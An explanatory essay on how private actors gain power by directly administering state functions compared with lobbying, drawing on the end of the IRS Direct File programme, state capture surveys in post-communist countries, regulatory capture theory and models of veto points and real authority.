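# Private Actors That Take Over State Functions: How Direct Administration Differs from Lobbying and How It Can Concentrate Power

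## State functions, private actors and concentrated power

A private firm or individual can gain power over the public by persuading the officials who run the state, or by doing part of the state's work directly, such as collecting taxes, paying benefits, policing streets or deciding who is entitled to what. Lobbying is the familiar form of persuasion. Direct administration is at least as old, and it raises different problems because the private actor doesn't have to persuade anyone. The end of one small American tax programme involved both lobbying and direct administration.

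Direct File was a free website through which Americans could send their income tax returns straight to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. It opened in 2024 and broke with what Route Fifty's *Direct File won't happen in 2026, IRS tells states* (2025) describes as a decades-long IRS policy of not competing with the tax preparation industry. The industry had a lot to lose, since the average American spends about $140 a year on preparing returns, according to Fortune (2025). A spokesman for Intuit, one of the largest sellers of tax software, called Direct File "a solution in search of a problem". Bloomberg Government's *Tax Prep, GOP-Aligned Groups Lobby to End IRS' Direct File* (2025) found from public disclosures that Intuit spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2025, though that sum covers every issue it lobbied on. *Time to Resurrect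 Direct File?* (Moynihan, 2026) puts the two biggest firms' lobbying at more than $7 million for the full year in which Direct File ended.

The firms' spending got them a hearing, but it did not give either of them the power to shut down the website. Sam Corcos, by contrast, had joined the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting unit that the Trump administration set up in 2025, after running a venture-backed health start-up. According to Moynihan, a scholar of public administration and an open critic of DOGE, Corcos met representatives of the tax industry and then ordered IRS officials to end the programme. In November 2025 the IRS told 25 states that Direct File would not return for the next filing season. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was also acting IRS commissioner, publicly defended the closure. The Journal of Accountancy's *IRS ends Direct File, shifts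 focus to Free File upgrades* reports that he argued few people had used the service and better alternatives existed. The Treasury therefore kept the legal right to decide, whoever had effective control.

A state function is a task performed with public authority, such as taxing, processing tax returns, spending public money, policing, defending, regulating or deciding entitlements. A private actor, such as Intuit, is a firm or person whose position rests on ownership or contract rather than election or regular public appointment. Outside influence means changing what officials decide while leaving them the power to decide, and lobbying is its lawful, open form. Direct administration means making or carrying out the state's decisions oneself, as a company does when it runs a prison under contract.

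Corcos doesn't fit the definition of a private actor well, because he held a government post when he gave the order and several in late 2026. The pair shows the difference between asking and ordering much more clearly than the difference between a private person and a public one, which is often blurred in practice.

Outside pressure that succeeds for a long time can lead to regulatory capture or state capture. In regulatory capture, a regulator consistently serves the industry it regulates instead of the public. A rail regulator would be captured, for example, if it approved every fare increase the railways asked for, regardless of the harm to passengers. State capture is broader and means private control over how a state's rules and decisions are made. The economist Joel Hellman and his colleagues applied the term to the former Soviet Union and Eastern Europe in the first decade after communism.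 *State Capture and Inequality* (David-Barrett, 2021) describes how businesspeople there, who became known as oligarchs, gained influence over laws and policy through personal connections or kickbacks. Researchers measured the practice by surveying firms. Hellman's group used "state capture" only for control over the making of rules, and "administrative corruption" for payments that distorted how the rules were applied.

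David-Barrett thinks this boundary no longer holds. In her account, captors also target the implementation of policy, through state-owned companies and the civil service, and the courts, auditors and media that might expose them. Politicians often drive the process themselves. Her wider usage fits recent cases better, but once "capture" includes a president stealing from a state fund, readers can no longer tell from the word alone whether a businessman or a politician holds the power.

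### Why private involvement proves nothing by itself

States have long governed partly through private actors. The Roman Republic auctioned the right to collect provincial taxes. Early modern navies licensed private ships to attack enemy trade. Virginia began as a company. *The Great Betrayal* (Lehdonvirta, 2023) describes how the founder of the Virginia Company of London started it in 1606 with money from four rich backers, then raised more through a public share offering. The company planned to build a town in North America, attract artisans and traders, and tax them, while a board of directors governed from London. The Crown took over the colony in 1624.

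Governments mostly rely on private firms for practical reasons. A firm may already have the ships, engineers or software, and a government that needs the job done this year cannot always wait to train its own people. Futurepolis' *A complete(-ish) guide to keeping Big Tech in check* quotes Joe Biden telling technology executives in 2021 that the private sector owned and operated most of America's critical infrastructure. Private work can also strengthen the state. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) sorts dealings between states and AI companies into four kinds, according to which side acts and whether the other side gains or loses power as a result. It places firms that supply military tools or improve public services among those that strengthen the state.

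Elected politicians can also lose control of a state function that no private firm has taken over. The Dutch tax authority is an example from the same Futurepolis interview. It needed an overhaul of its computer systems that officials expected to take six years, and until the overhaul ends, parliament cannot put changes to the tax system into effect even if it votes for them. The authority had trusted that the technology would work and had neglected to keep its own expertise.

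### Four questions for sorting an arrangement

A company's presence alone is little basis for judging an arrangement, so it helps to ask who makes the decision, who carries it out, who can see what happened, and who can remove whoever carried it out.

Whether the public can see how the work is done is the easiest question to neglect. Marietje Schaake, a Dutch former member of the European Parliament who now works at Stanford University, raises it in Stanford HAI's *The Tech Coup* (2024), an interview about her book of that name. American journalists can demand government records under the Freedom of Information Act. When a company does the government's work, journalists keep that right but can get less from it, because the company may not keep records to the standard the law expects of a public body, or may refuse to hand them over as trade secrets.

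Here is how four ordinary cases come out.

| | Who decides? | Who carries it out? | Who can see what happened? | Who can remove the doer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbyist | The official | The agency | The public, in part, through spending disclosures and agency records | The client; an official can also just stop listening |
| Road contractor | The highway agency | The contractor | Inspectors, and anyone who drives on the road | The agency, which can hire another builder |
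| Consultant who drafts rules | The official who signs, choosing among options the consultant framed | The consultant writes; the agency enforces | Everyone sees the final text, few see the drafts | The agency, at any time, though the rule stays in force |
| Firm that runs a payment system | The legislature sets entitlements; the firm's software settles many single cases | The firm | Mainly the firm, which keeps the logs | The state, once it has another system ready |

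The road contractor does far more of the state's work than the lobbyist but is, if anything, less worrying, because anyone can inspect the road and other firms can pave. The consultant is harder to judge. An agency can end the engagement in an afternoon, but an exemption that the consultant wrote into paragraph nine may last for decades. How worrying the payment firm is depends on how long the state would take to get another system ready. The firm is just a supplier if that would take a month, but if it would take five years, ministers know that pensioners will need the firm's cooperation every week until then.

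These questions sort arrangements by how much power someone could exercise, not by motive or by how much power anyone has abused. A scrupulously honest payment firm can therefore raise more concern than a corrupt road builder. By the same questions, Corcos's role is less alarming than the Direct File story alone would suggest, because someone could still remove him from at least part of his work. Moynihan notes that Bessent later took him off the Treasury's AI work.

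### How functions pass into private hands

Private actors take over state functions by four main routes. The most open is charter, by which a state grants a company powers of government outright. Virginia was a modest case. By the nineteenth century, the far larger British East India Company had a private army, a governing structure and its own tax collection, as Singh and Reuel mention in discussing the predecessors of today's technology firms.

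Private actors who control officials change whose wishes those officials serve without changing the law or the offices. In South Africa, President Jacob Zuma let the Gupta family, who owned businesses in computing, mining and defence, influence appointments to the cabinet and to state-owned companies. The family then received large state contracts, and its television channel gave Zuma favourable coverage in return. David-Barrett treats this as one of the most widely recognised cases of state capture.

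The third route is appointment, in which a person from business takes a public post, sometimes a temporary one, and uses its authority directly. Corcos entered government this way. The anthropologist Janine Wedel used the term "institutional nomads" for Russians who moved between public and private roles, depending on which was more advantageous at the time, and could therefore escape the rules of either.

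Private actors most commonly take over state functions by contract. A government hires a firm to perform a task and usually intends to keep making the decisions itself. Sometimes, though, it hires a firm to do what its own agencies are not allowed to do. Schaake gives the example of police hacking. In many jurisdictions the police may not hack into a suspect's devices, so they hire a company to do it and can then say that the police do not hack.

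These routes overlap. In Brazil, successive presidents let a coalition of parties called Centrão choose who ran key ministries and state companies, in exchange for votes in the legislature. Those appointees granted overpriced contracts to the construction company Odebrecht, which paid kickbacks to the officials and the parties. Odebrecht used its control of officials to win contracts, then used the proceeds to buy more control. It arranged its hierarchy to mirror the government's, so that the chief executive dealt with the president and subordinates dealt with their counterparts.

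### Why the subject appears among catastrophic risks

Ordinary favouritism is expensive, but a country can usually recover from it. A government that overpays a builder it favours wastes money, but the next government can stop doing so. Even Direct File could come back, although most of the team that built it has quit and a new team would have to learn the work from scratch.

People who study catastrophic risks, meaning harms so large that a society might never recover from them, worry more narrowly about control that nobody can later reverse. Concentrated power is power over many people held by so few that no one else can effectively refuse, correct or remove the holders. Stuart England came close to this. It had laws and courts, but according to Lehdonvirta, the sovereign could use the royal prerogative at any time to override laws, extract levies and expropriate businesses. This control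 was not permanent, because Parliament and its allies removed two Stuart kings, one through a civil war and the other through a Dutch invasion.

David-Barrett partly explains how such power might last. People who have captured a state weaken the courts, auditors and press that could constrain them. They enjoy impunity while in power but face investigation and trial if they lose it, so they have a strong reason to change the rules on elections or term limits and stay. Each step makes them harder to remove. Her cases mostly concern politicians, however, and a private actor without public office needs either a compliant officeholder or something the state cannot do without.

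Some researchers worry that advanced AI could let a small group seize a state without needing the cooperation of many people. Less speculatively, Chesterman (2026) points out in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that a few private companies largely control decisions about frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, including what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. Chesterman also stresses that states keep formidable powers, and cites American export controls on advanced chips, which have restricted who can obtain the computing power to build such systems.

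There are serious arguments that this fear is overstated. Singh and Reuel cite Susana Coroado's 2023 argument that large technology companies will not replace states, because economic power does not necessarily aim at political power and may be unable to substitute for it. Muldoon (2022), reviewing Lehdonvirta's *Cloud Empires*, argues that any comparison between platforms and states has a hard limit because only states hold the monopoly on violence. Both are arguments against the idea that a company would openly take a government's place. They are weaker objections to the concern that a company could leave the government in place but control what it can do. Coroado allows that large technology companies' wealth may enable them to capture, subdue or ignore political power.

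### Schaake's *The Tech Coup* and the question of intent

Schaake's *The Tech Coup* (2024) is the fullest popular statement of the worry. It argues that companies now hold capabilities once exclusive to states, without the checks that states operate under. The Israeli firm NSO Group sells Pegasus, spyware that gives its buyers the hacking powers of an intelligence service. Security companies attack hackers across borders in the name of defending their clients. Elon Musk has decided who in Ukraine may connect to Starlink, his satellite internet service. Schaake's concern extends beyond the largest companies, since NSO is tiny compared with Google. In *Resisting the Tech Coup*, she told Hendrix (2024) that "coup" refers to a power grab, or to the erosion of democratic governments' power. She also asked where companies get the legitimacy to make fundamental decisions about national security.

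She uses a single word for examples that differ in who makes the decisions. A government that buys Pegasus chooses the targets itself, so the decision remains with the state, even if it is a bad one. In her account of Starlink in Ukraine, the owner made the decision. Cases like Starlink best support her title.

Schaake's main remedy, which she calls a public accountability extension, would hold technology companies to the same transparency and accountability laws as government bodies when the companies carry out government tasks. The Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The Tech Coup* calls this her most promising proposal but says she offers little advice on how to build the political will to pass it. GCN Press' *Should We Regulate Big Tech?* quotes a passage in which she writes that "coup" may even understate the "takeover and remaking" of the US government.

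Unlike a coup, though, many of these takeovers seem to have been unplanned. Lehdonvirta, an economic sociologist at Oxford, rejects what he calls the "evil man" theory of the internet. Pierre Omidyar, who founded eBay, sincerely hoped that online traders would keep order among themselves. They did while the communities were small, but informal trust broke down once millions of strangers were trading. Every founder who kept a large market going wrote official rules and enforced them. Even Ross Ulbricht, the libertarian who ran the drug marketplace Silk Road, resorted to coercion. Nobody had given these founders a state function by charter, contract or any other route. They began governing because the markets they had built needed it and nobody else was there to do it.

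Governments have sometimes wanted private actors to take over state functions. *The Enterprise of Platform Governance Development* argues that states which cannot easily regulate behaviour on platforms have reasons to encourage the platforms to develop something like state capacity. Singh and Reuel concede that they cannot tell whether AI companies undermine states on purpose. Schaake also largely accepts that governments share responsibility. She told Futurepolis that companies have "simply taken the space that they've been given", and her book criticises democratic governments at least as much as technology firms.

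The objection is right about blame, but it does little to show that the resulting power is harmless. If well-meaning people end up ruling because somebody had to, then choosing well-meaning founders is not much of a safeguard. According to Lehdonvirta, Amazon was at first good to the merchants on its marketplace. Once it was dominant, it raised its levies, bent the rules in favour of insiders and took over some of the merchants' most successful product lines. A merchant who lost a business that way had the same complaint whether or not Jeff Bezos had planned it from the start.

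## How lobbying and regulatory capture work from outside

Intuit wanted Direct File closed, but only officials could close it. A company in that position can offer officials something in return for a decision, or help those who already agree with it. If it succeeds for long enough, an agency may come to serve the company's industry.

### Buying a decision

The economists Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman set out the standard model of exchange in *Protection for Sale* (1994), which explains how industries obtain tariffs. Each organised industry first tells the government how much it will contribute under each possible policy. The government then chooses the policy that makes G as large as possible:

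G = C + aW

Here C is total contributions, W is the whole population's welfare, and a is the weight the government gives to a dollar of public welfare compared with a dollar of contributions. If a is zero, the government chooses whichever policy brings in the most contributions. As a rises, contributors must give more to get a policy that harms the public.

Suppose a tax exemption is worth $30 million to one firm and costs everyone else $50 million, so that welfare falls by $20 million. If a is 1, the government requires at least $20 million to grant the exemption, and the firm is willing to pay that. If a is 2, the government requires at least $40 million, which is more than the exemption is worth to the firm, so the firm doesn't pay. If the people who lose from the exemption also organise, they can offer up to $50 million to stop it, and the firm loses at any value of a. In equilibrium,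 the government acts as if each dollar of an organised group's welfare had a weight of 1 + a and each dollar of everyone else's had a weight of a.

When Pinelopi Goldberg and Giovanni Maggi fitted the model to American trade barriers in 1999, they found that the government valued welfare at least fifty times as highly as contributions. At that rate the $30 million exemption would cost a billion dollars, and nobody would buy it. This is reassuring if contributions are the main way money influences policy, but Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan argued in 2013 that they may not be, because a group can also threaten to fund an official's opponent. If the official gives in, the group never has to spend the money, so the contributions researchers can count may account for only a small part of the influence.

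### Helping officials who already agree

Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them. Viewing lobbying as an exchange does not explain this, because a firm has little reason to pay for a vote it already has. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff's *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) proposes that legislators care about more issues than they have time for, and that lobbyists give sympathetic legislators free work, such as research, draft amendments and news of how colleagues plan to vote.

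Lobbying can work like a matching grant. A senator might care about both rural hospitals and drone deliveries, and have staff with 40 hours a week for the two. If a drone company's lobbyists match every hour the staff spend on drones, those 40 hours can produce 80 hours' progress on drones but only 40 on hospitals. The drone bill is then the one that gets finished, even though the senator's opinions haven't changed.

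This kind of lobbying is harder to condemn than buying votes, since the senator is pursuing a goal that voters may have endorsed. It is also harder to detect, because comparing votes before and after the lobbying will show no difference. The effect is that nobody had time to write the hospital bill. Groups that can't afford researchers cannot offer the same help, however many people they represent.

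### When a regulator serves its industry

The economist George Stigler applied similar reasoning to whole agencies in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry tends to acquire its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Hellman and Kaufmann's *State Capture in Transition*, a submission to South Africa's inquiry into state capture). An industry may want subsidies, but it often prefers rules that keep out competitors. It usually gets its way because each firm has a lot at stake, while each customer loses too little to study the rules.

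Stigler's evidence included American states' limits on truck weights in the early 1930s. States where farmers owned many trucks allowed heavier loads. Limits were tighter where railways carried freight mainly over short distances and so competed directly with trucks. The pattern fits his theory well, but it shows who benefited from the rules more clearly than who brought them about.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss thought scholars had become too quick to infer capture from results like these. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), they ask anyone alleging capture to set out what the public interest requires, in a form others can dispute, and to show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry. The accuser must also show that the industry intended the change and acted in a way that could plausibly have caused it. They distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better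 off with no regulation at all, from weak capture, where the industry has reduced the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. The distinction affects the remedy, because abolishing a weakly captured agency would make the public worse off.

The closure of Direct File would probably not meet their test for capture on present evidence. It clearly suited the tax software firms, but Bessent disputed that the service was worth keeping, and a cost-cutter might have closed a small programme without any prompting. One decision is also weak evidence that an agency consistently serves an industry.

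### A survey of firms that bought laws

Most studies of capture have to infer it from policies, but *Seize the State, Seize the Day* (Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, 2000) draws on what firms themselves reported. The World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development surveyed nearly 4,000 firms in 22 former communist countries between June and August 1999. The survey covered 125 to 150 firms in most countries and 552 in Russia.

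A companion paper, *Measuring Governance, Corruption, and State Capture* (Hellman, Jones and colleagues, 2000), describes the method. Local interviewers picked firms at random from business directories until they had filled quotas, including one for small firms and one for state-owned firms, then interviewed the managers in person. To check whether people in some countries simply complained more than people in others, the researchers compared managers' ratings of things like the telephone service with outside measures such as the number of lines per person. They found little sign of national bias.

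Hellman and colleagues measured influence as well as state capture and administrative corruption. A firm has influence if its size or its ties to the state let it shape rules without illicit payments. Officials get most of the gain from administrative corruption, firms get most of the gain from influence, and the two share the gain from state capture.

On average, about 9% of firms in a country admitted paying to shape laws or decrees ("captor" firms), and 7% reported having influence. Only 21 of 343 firms were in both groups. The influential firms were typically large, state-owned firms that dated from the communist era and had easy access to officials. Captors were more often new private firms with insecure property rights and few government connections, and they seem to have paid for the kind of influence that the older firms had inherited.

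The researchers also asked every manager how much six kinds of purchase, including those of parliamentary votes, presidential decrees and court rulings, had affected the business. They used the average share reporting a significant effect as an index of the "capture economy". It ranged from 6% in Uzbekistan to 41% in Azerbaijan, with Russia and Ukraine both at 32%. They classed eleven countries as high-capture. A low score didn't necessarily mean good government, since authoritarian Belarus and Uzbekistan also scored low, probably because their private firms were too weak to capture anything.

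Captors prospered only in the high-capture group:

| Real sales growth over the previous three years | These firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Captor firms, high-capture countries | 31.1% | 8.3% |
| Captor firms, low-capture countries | 13.0% | 20.9% |
| Influential firms, all countries | 32.3% | 14.9% |
| Firms paying high administrative bribes, all countries | 11.2% | 17.3% |

The captors' lead in high-capture countries is too large to attribute to chance. Their lag in other countries could be due to chance, because the sample of captors there was small and the estimate imprecise. Hellman and Kaufmann's later submission gives a smaller lead, with captors growing "more than twice as fast" as other firms in high-capture countries.

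Hellman and colleagues then controlled for each firm's country, size, sector and origin. Their estimates imply that captors would grow 23 percentage points less than similar firms in a country with no capture, and that each ten-point rise in the index would narrow that gap by 12 percentage points. Paying for laws therefore brought faster growth only once the index passed about 19%, which is between Albania's score and Romania's.

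In a capture economy, officials could privately sell property protection and contract enforcement because the state provided them poorly to most firms. According to Hellman and Kaufmann, captors in these countries were more than five times as likely as other firms to report that their property rights had become more secure. Where the courts protect everyone, a firm gains little by paying for its own protection. Parliament and political rivals also make it harder for an official to deliver a tailor-made law.

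The captors' success hurt other firms. Sales across all firms grew by 11.1% in high-capture countries and 21.4% in low-capture ones. Some of that gap surely reflects other differences between countries such as Moldova and Slovenia, but it remained after the researchers adjusted for firm characteristics.

Perhaps officials demanded money from firms that were already growing fast. The researchers replied that fast growth would then have made the same firms both influential and captors, but few firms were both. They got similar results when they predicted which firms would become captors from each firm's founding date and how insecure its property had been earlier. This helps but isn't conclusive, because a firm's age can affect its growth directly. The sample also included few of the giant private companies that made the oligarchs famous. The study is therefore better evidence about ambitious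 mid-sized firms, which the researchers call embryonic oligarchs. Even those firms expected to lose most of their lead within three years.

### How far the word "capture" should stretch

Surveys about bribes are less useful in countries where influence is mostly legal. Hellman and Kaufmann later argued that capture often breaks no law, since people who shape the rules can also shape those on lobbying and campaign finance. In *State Capture Matters* (2024), Kaufmann tried to measure capture across 172 countries from 1996 to 2022. His index averages three components: corruption and dependence in courts, legislatures and media; unequal access to politics and policy; and an "enabling environment" that covers the quality of governance and the concentration of income and wealth.

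The United States and Chile rank considerably worse on this index than on conventional measures of corruption, while the Nordic countries do well on both. For 45% of countries, the two rankings differ by at least ten percentile points. Kaufmann takes this as a sign that corruption measures make rich countries look better than they are, because the powerful there can get what they want legally. He may be right, but inequality makes up about a sixth of the index, so a country with many billionaires scores worse even if they never try to influence the government. Results for Development, which hosts the data on its page *State Capture Matters*, also urges caution because all such datasets have margins of error.

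Kaufmann distinguishes capture of the state by outsiders from capture by its own leaders, but his index scores both on the same scale. Ismail (2025), in *Varieties of state capture*, objects that scholars now apply the term "state capture" to so many places, from South Korea to the Democratic Republic of Congo, that it is hard to tell apart from older terms such as clientelism and crony capitalism. Ismail would keep the term and sort cases by how democratic a country is and how strong its institutions are. If a country enforces its rules, captors have to change them or the people in charge of them, as the Guptas did in South Africa. Otherwise, they can make a private deal and ignore the rules.

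The World Bank's *State Capture Analysis*, a guide for practitioners, takes a middle position. Unlike the original definition, it includes manipulating how policy is carried out, but it still focuses on a small group of private beneficiaries. That focus makes it more useful than Kaufmann's single scale for studying private power.

### What AI and technology companies spend

Most of the money in American politics is spent legally. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025. That is a very large lobbying budget, but only just over 0.01% of the company's revenue.

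Election spending has grown much larger. Leading the Future, a super PAC, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, and its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state races. That month Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. These figures predate most of the 2026 midterm campaign, so they understate what the industry spent on it.

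Individuals can spend on the same scale. Elon Musk put more than $250 million into the 2024 election. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for tighter rules on political money, calls him President Trump's top donor in *The Rise of America's Broligarchy and What to Do About It*. It adds that technology billionaires helped pay for the winning campaign in ways that would have been illegal a few elections earlier.

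### What limits outside influence

A company that lobbies needs an official to agree, however much it spends, because it cannot issue government orders itself. An official who refuses may lose votes at the next election. Direct File, the IRS's free tax-filing program, survived the tax industry's opposition until a new administration put different people in charge.

Rivals lobby as well. In Grossman and Helpman's model, if every citizen belongs to an organised industry, the competing offers cancel out and the government chooses free trade, although the industries still pay political contributions. AI companies don't all want the same policies, as the gifts to Leading the Future and Public First Action show. Hellman and Kaufmann consider competition, both for political influence and in the economy, among the most effective protections against capture.

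Lobbying and regulatory capture leave a partly public record. Anyone can look up how much Meta spends on lobbying, and new laws and appointments are hard to hide. Ismail finds that capture is easiest to expose in democracies with strong institutions, because captors there must work through formal decisions. In South Africa, journalists and civic groups helped stop a proposed nuclear deal with Russia's state energy company that would have left the country heavily in debt.

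Finally, a new official can reverse what the last one did, so political connections can lose their value. Kaufmann describes a study by Raymond Fisman in which the shares of well-connected Indonesian companies fell when there were bad rumours about President Suharto's health. Fisman concluded that much of those companies' value came from their connections. In the United States, Jordi Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found in 2012 that lobbyists who had once worked for a senator lost about 24% of their revenue when that senator left office.

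The survey of former communist countries also suggests that political freedom limits capture. Hellman and colleagues estimate that moving from partial to fuller civil liberties could lower the capture index by 15 to 30 percentage points. The estimate comes from comparing countries at one time, so it cannot show that any particular country would improve that much.

### How money and job moves weaken the limits

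But a rich industry can weaken each of these limits in advance. An official's consent is a weak check if the industry helped choose the official. Campaign money can put a sympathetic candidate in office, and the threat of spending against them can deter other politicians from opposing the industry. Neither requires a deal over a particular vote.

Jobs can also influence regulators. U4 (2014), an anti-corruption research centre, describes a "revolving door" in which regulators leave for the industry they oversaw and people from the industry take public posts. A regulator who hopes for a job may go easy on a future employer without receiving any offer. Someone who comes from the industry may sincerely believe that what is good for it is good for the country. Many such people are useful because they understand the business, and banning such moves would leave some agencies short of expertise.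 Still, each move makes it more likely that an official will agree with the industry before anyone lobbies them.

Some evidence suggests that political connections soften enforcement. Kaufmann cites research on American commercial banks from 2000 to 2015 that found politically influential banks were less likely to face formal action from regulators. Well-run banks might also be better at gaining political influence, which would explain part of the pattern.

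Competition between corporate lobbyists does little to protect the public on issues where the companies agree. Two AI companies may fight over export controls and still both prefer a weak liability law. Most of the people whom that law would leave without compensation don't know it yet, so they have no lobbyist. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why large groups with small individual stakes organise badly, and more spending by companies doesn't fix that.

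Disclosure reveals less about influence the further that influence is from registered lobbying. A quarterly spending total does not show which conversations affected a decision. A former regulator can advise a company on how to approach old colleagues and never contact them personally. When the hope of a future job influences an official's decision, there is no payment to disclose.

Even elections may do little to undo capture. Hellman found that some post-communist countries became stuck halfway through reform because the firms that had gained from the early reforms used their influence to block the rest. Hellman and Kaufmann call this a "partial reform equilibrium". The same can happen in a two-party system if an industry funds both parties, since whichever party wins can still have obligations to that industry.

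Samsung in South Korea shows how much influence an established company can have from outside government. According to Ismail, drawing on the political scientist Jong-sung You, anti-corruption reforms pushed Samsung away from bribery and towards shaping the rules on tax, inheritance and corporate governance that let the Lee family keep control of the company. After mass protests helped to drive President Park Geun-hye from office, the family still had to win over her reformist successor, Moon Jae-in. Senior members of the family met him and kept their close ties to the state.

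## What changes when a private actor administers directly

Samsung's owners had to win over a new president because whoever held that office still made the decisions they cared about. A firm that runs part of the state's administration needs to persuade officials less often. It can act before anyone else agrees, and people who object must then undo what it has done. It sees the state's files and can influence what the officials overseeing it learn from them. It also makes the small choices that written rules leave open, and if the state dismisses it, the service may stop. Direct administration therefore differs from lobbying in consent, burden of action, information, discretion and exit. Few arrangements differ in all five ways, so this section discusses each separately.

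### Acting before anyone agrees

Most lobbying to change policy fails. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) and found that 60% of campaigns did not change policy. Money explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. The organisations that played a major part each spent an average of $2 million a year on lobbying, according to Pacific Standard's *K Street and the Status Quo*, but they faced a system that heavily favours existing policy.

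Much of that bias comes from veto points, the people or bodies whose consent an action needs. An American bill has to get through subcommittees, full committees and votes in both houses, and then past the president. A private administrator skips all of these when it acts within a power the state has already handed over. For example, a company that reviews benefit claims can deny one without a vote in Congress.

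Once someone has acted, the bias towards the status quo protects the act. *Unilateral Action and Presidential Power* (Moe and Howell, 1999) explains how this helps American presidents. A president's order is already in effect when Congress responds. To reverse it, opponents must get a bill past every veto point, while the president's allies need to block it at only one. Few members will fight hard to defend Congress's powers, since each answers to a separate district and would rather leave that work to colleagues. If a bill does pass, the president can veto it, and Congress has overridden only about 7% of vetoes.

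Moe and Howell represent the contest between Congress and the president as positions on a line. As an invented example, suppose policy stands at 20 on a scale of 0 to 100. The middle member of Congress wants 40, the president wants 80, and the member whose vote decides whether a veto survives wants 60. If only Congress can initiate a change, it passes a bill at 40, and the president signs because 40 is closer to 80 than 20 is. A president who can act alone moves policy to 60. Congress would like to return it to 40, but the member at 60 won't help override the veto. Moving policy to 80 would be a mistake, because that member would then prefer a bill at 41, and Congress could pass it over a veto.

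A private administrator is in a weaker position than a president. A contractor has no veto or constitutional standing, and a minister can often overrule it with a letter. The private actor keeps the advantage of moving first only while an official protects what it has done, or once that has become too hard to undo.

### What six consents and four reversals are worth

Plans that need many approvals tend to fail because the probabilities of getting each one multiply, making it less likely that all will be granted. Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky made this point in *Implementation* (1973), a study of a federal development programme in Oakland, California. According to the review essay *The EDA in Oakland*, they blamed "the complexity of joint action", meaning the number of participants who had to agree and then keep agreeing.

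The same multiplication, with illustrative figures, can be used to compare a lobbyist with a private administrator. Suppose a firm lobbies to end a public programme and needs the consent of six bodies, each of which decides independently and has a 50% chance of agreeing. The firm succeeds with probability 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. Suppose instead that a private administrator has already cancelled the programme, and that four bodies each have an independent 30% chance of reversing the cancellation. The cancellation stands only if none of them reverses it, which has a probability of 0.7⁴, or 24%.

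On these numbers, acting first makes success 15 times as likely. But real veto points are rarely independent, because one party may control several and a shift in public mood can sway them all. The table shows how the result changes if a single decision settles the matter for every body half the time or every time.

| | Six consents, all needed first | Cancellation survives four possible reversals |
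|---|---|---|
| Bodies decide independently | 1.6% | 24% |
| Bodies move together half of the time | 26% | 47% |
| Bodies always move together | 50% | 70% |

Correlation between veto points raises both figures, but it raises the lobbyist's far more. When one party or patron controls every veto point, the lobbyist has a 50% chance, not far below the administrator's 70%. Direct administration therefore offers the biggest advantage where power is divided, which is also where constitutional checks obstruct lobbyists most.

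The gap also depends on the other assumptions. If each of the six bodies had an 80% chance of agreeing, asking first would succeed 26% of the time, slightly more often than acting first. A lobbyist can also try again the next year, and a second independent attempt at each body would raise the chance of its consent from 50% to 75% and the overall chance to 18%. The administrator's 24% leaves out the difficulty of winning the post or contract. A firm with less than about a one-in-fifteen chance of winning it would do better to lobby.

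The example favors the opponents in one respect, because any one of the four bodies can reverse the cancellation alone. If all four had to agree to reverse it, as they might to pass a new law, the cancellation would survive more than 99% of the time. Even a successful reversal may come too late. The federal humanities grants that officials cancelled in 2025 stopped paying for research before any court had heard a challenge.

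Acting first helps a private administrator most when the goal is to stop something. Building something new still requires staff, money and the cooperation of other agencies, so a private administrator faces the same problem Pressman and Wildavsky described for any other administrator.

### Who knows enough to decide

An official may sign every decision and still control few of them. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an economic model of how this happens. It distinguishes formal authority, the legal right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision and often lies with whoever holds the information.

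In the model, a principal, such as an agency, has formal authority over an agent, such as a contractor. Both look into a set of possible projects. The principal learns enough to choose well with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. A principal who is informed picks her own favourite. If only the agent is informed, she approves his proposal, because choosing blindly could produce something worse. The agent therefore decides in effect with probability

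(1 − E)e

A contractor who knows the subject well might have an e of 0.9. If the agency has good experts and E is 0.8, the contractor decides with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. If most of the experts leave and E falls to 0.2, that probability rises to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The contractor's real authority has quadrupled, although the law, the contract and the official who signs have not changed.

How much the agency loses depends on how closely the contractor's aims match its own. Leaving aside the cost of supervision, the principal's expected benefit is

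EB + (1 − E)eαB

Here B is the value of her favourite project, and α is the fraction of that value she can expect from the agent's favourite. If B is 100 and α is 0.9, losing the experts cuts the expected benefit from 96 to 85. If α is only 0.4, the benefit falls from 87 to 49. An agency therefore loses less from lacking expertise when its contractor shares its preferences, but a new owner could change the contractor's preferences.

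Supervision can also discourage initiative, because a contractor who expects the agency to overrule him has less reason to study the question. This is a serious argument for leaving private administrators some discretion, and it is strongest for new problems that the agency has no experience with. It doesn't apply to embezzlement and other conduct that everyone already knows is wrong, where, as Aghion and Tirole point out, closer checking makes people behave better.

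The model assumes that the agent's proposals are, on average, better for the principal than doing nothing. An agency that thought most of its contractor's proposals were harmful should refuse any it couldn't check. But it can refuse only if doing nothing is acceptable, which it isn't for an agency that has to pay people's pensions on Friday.

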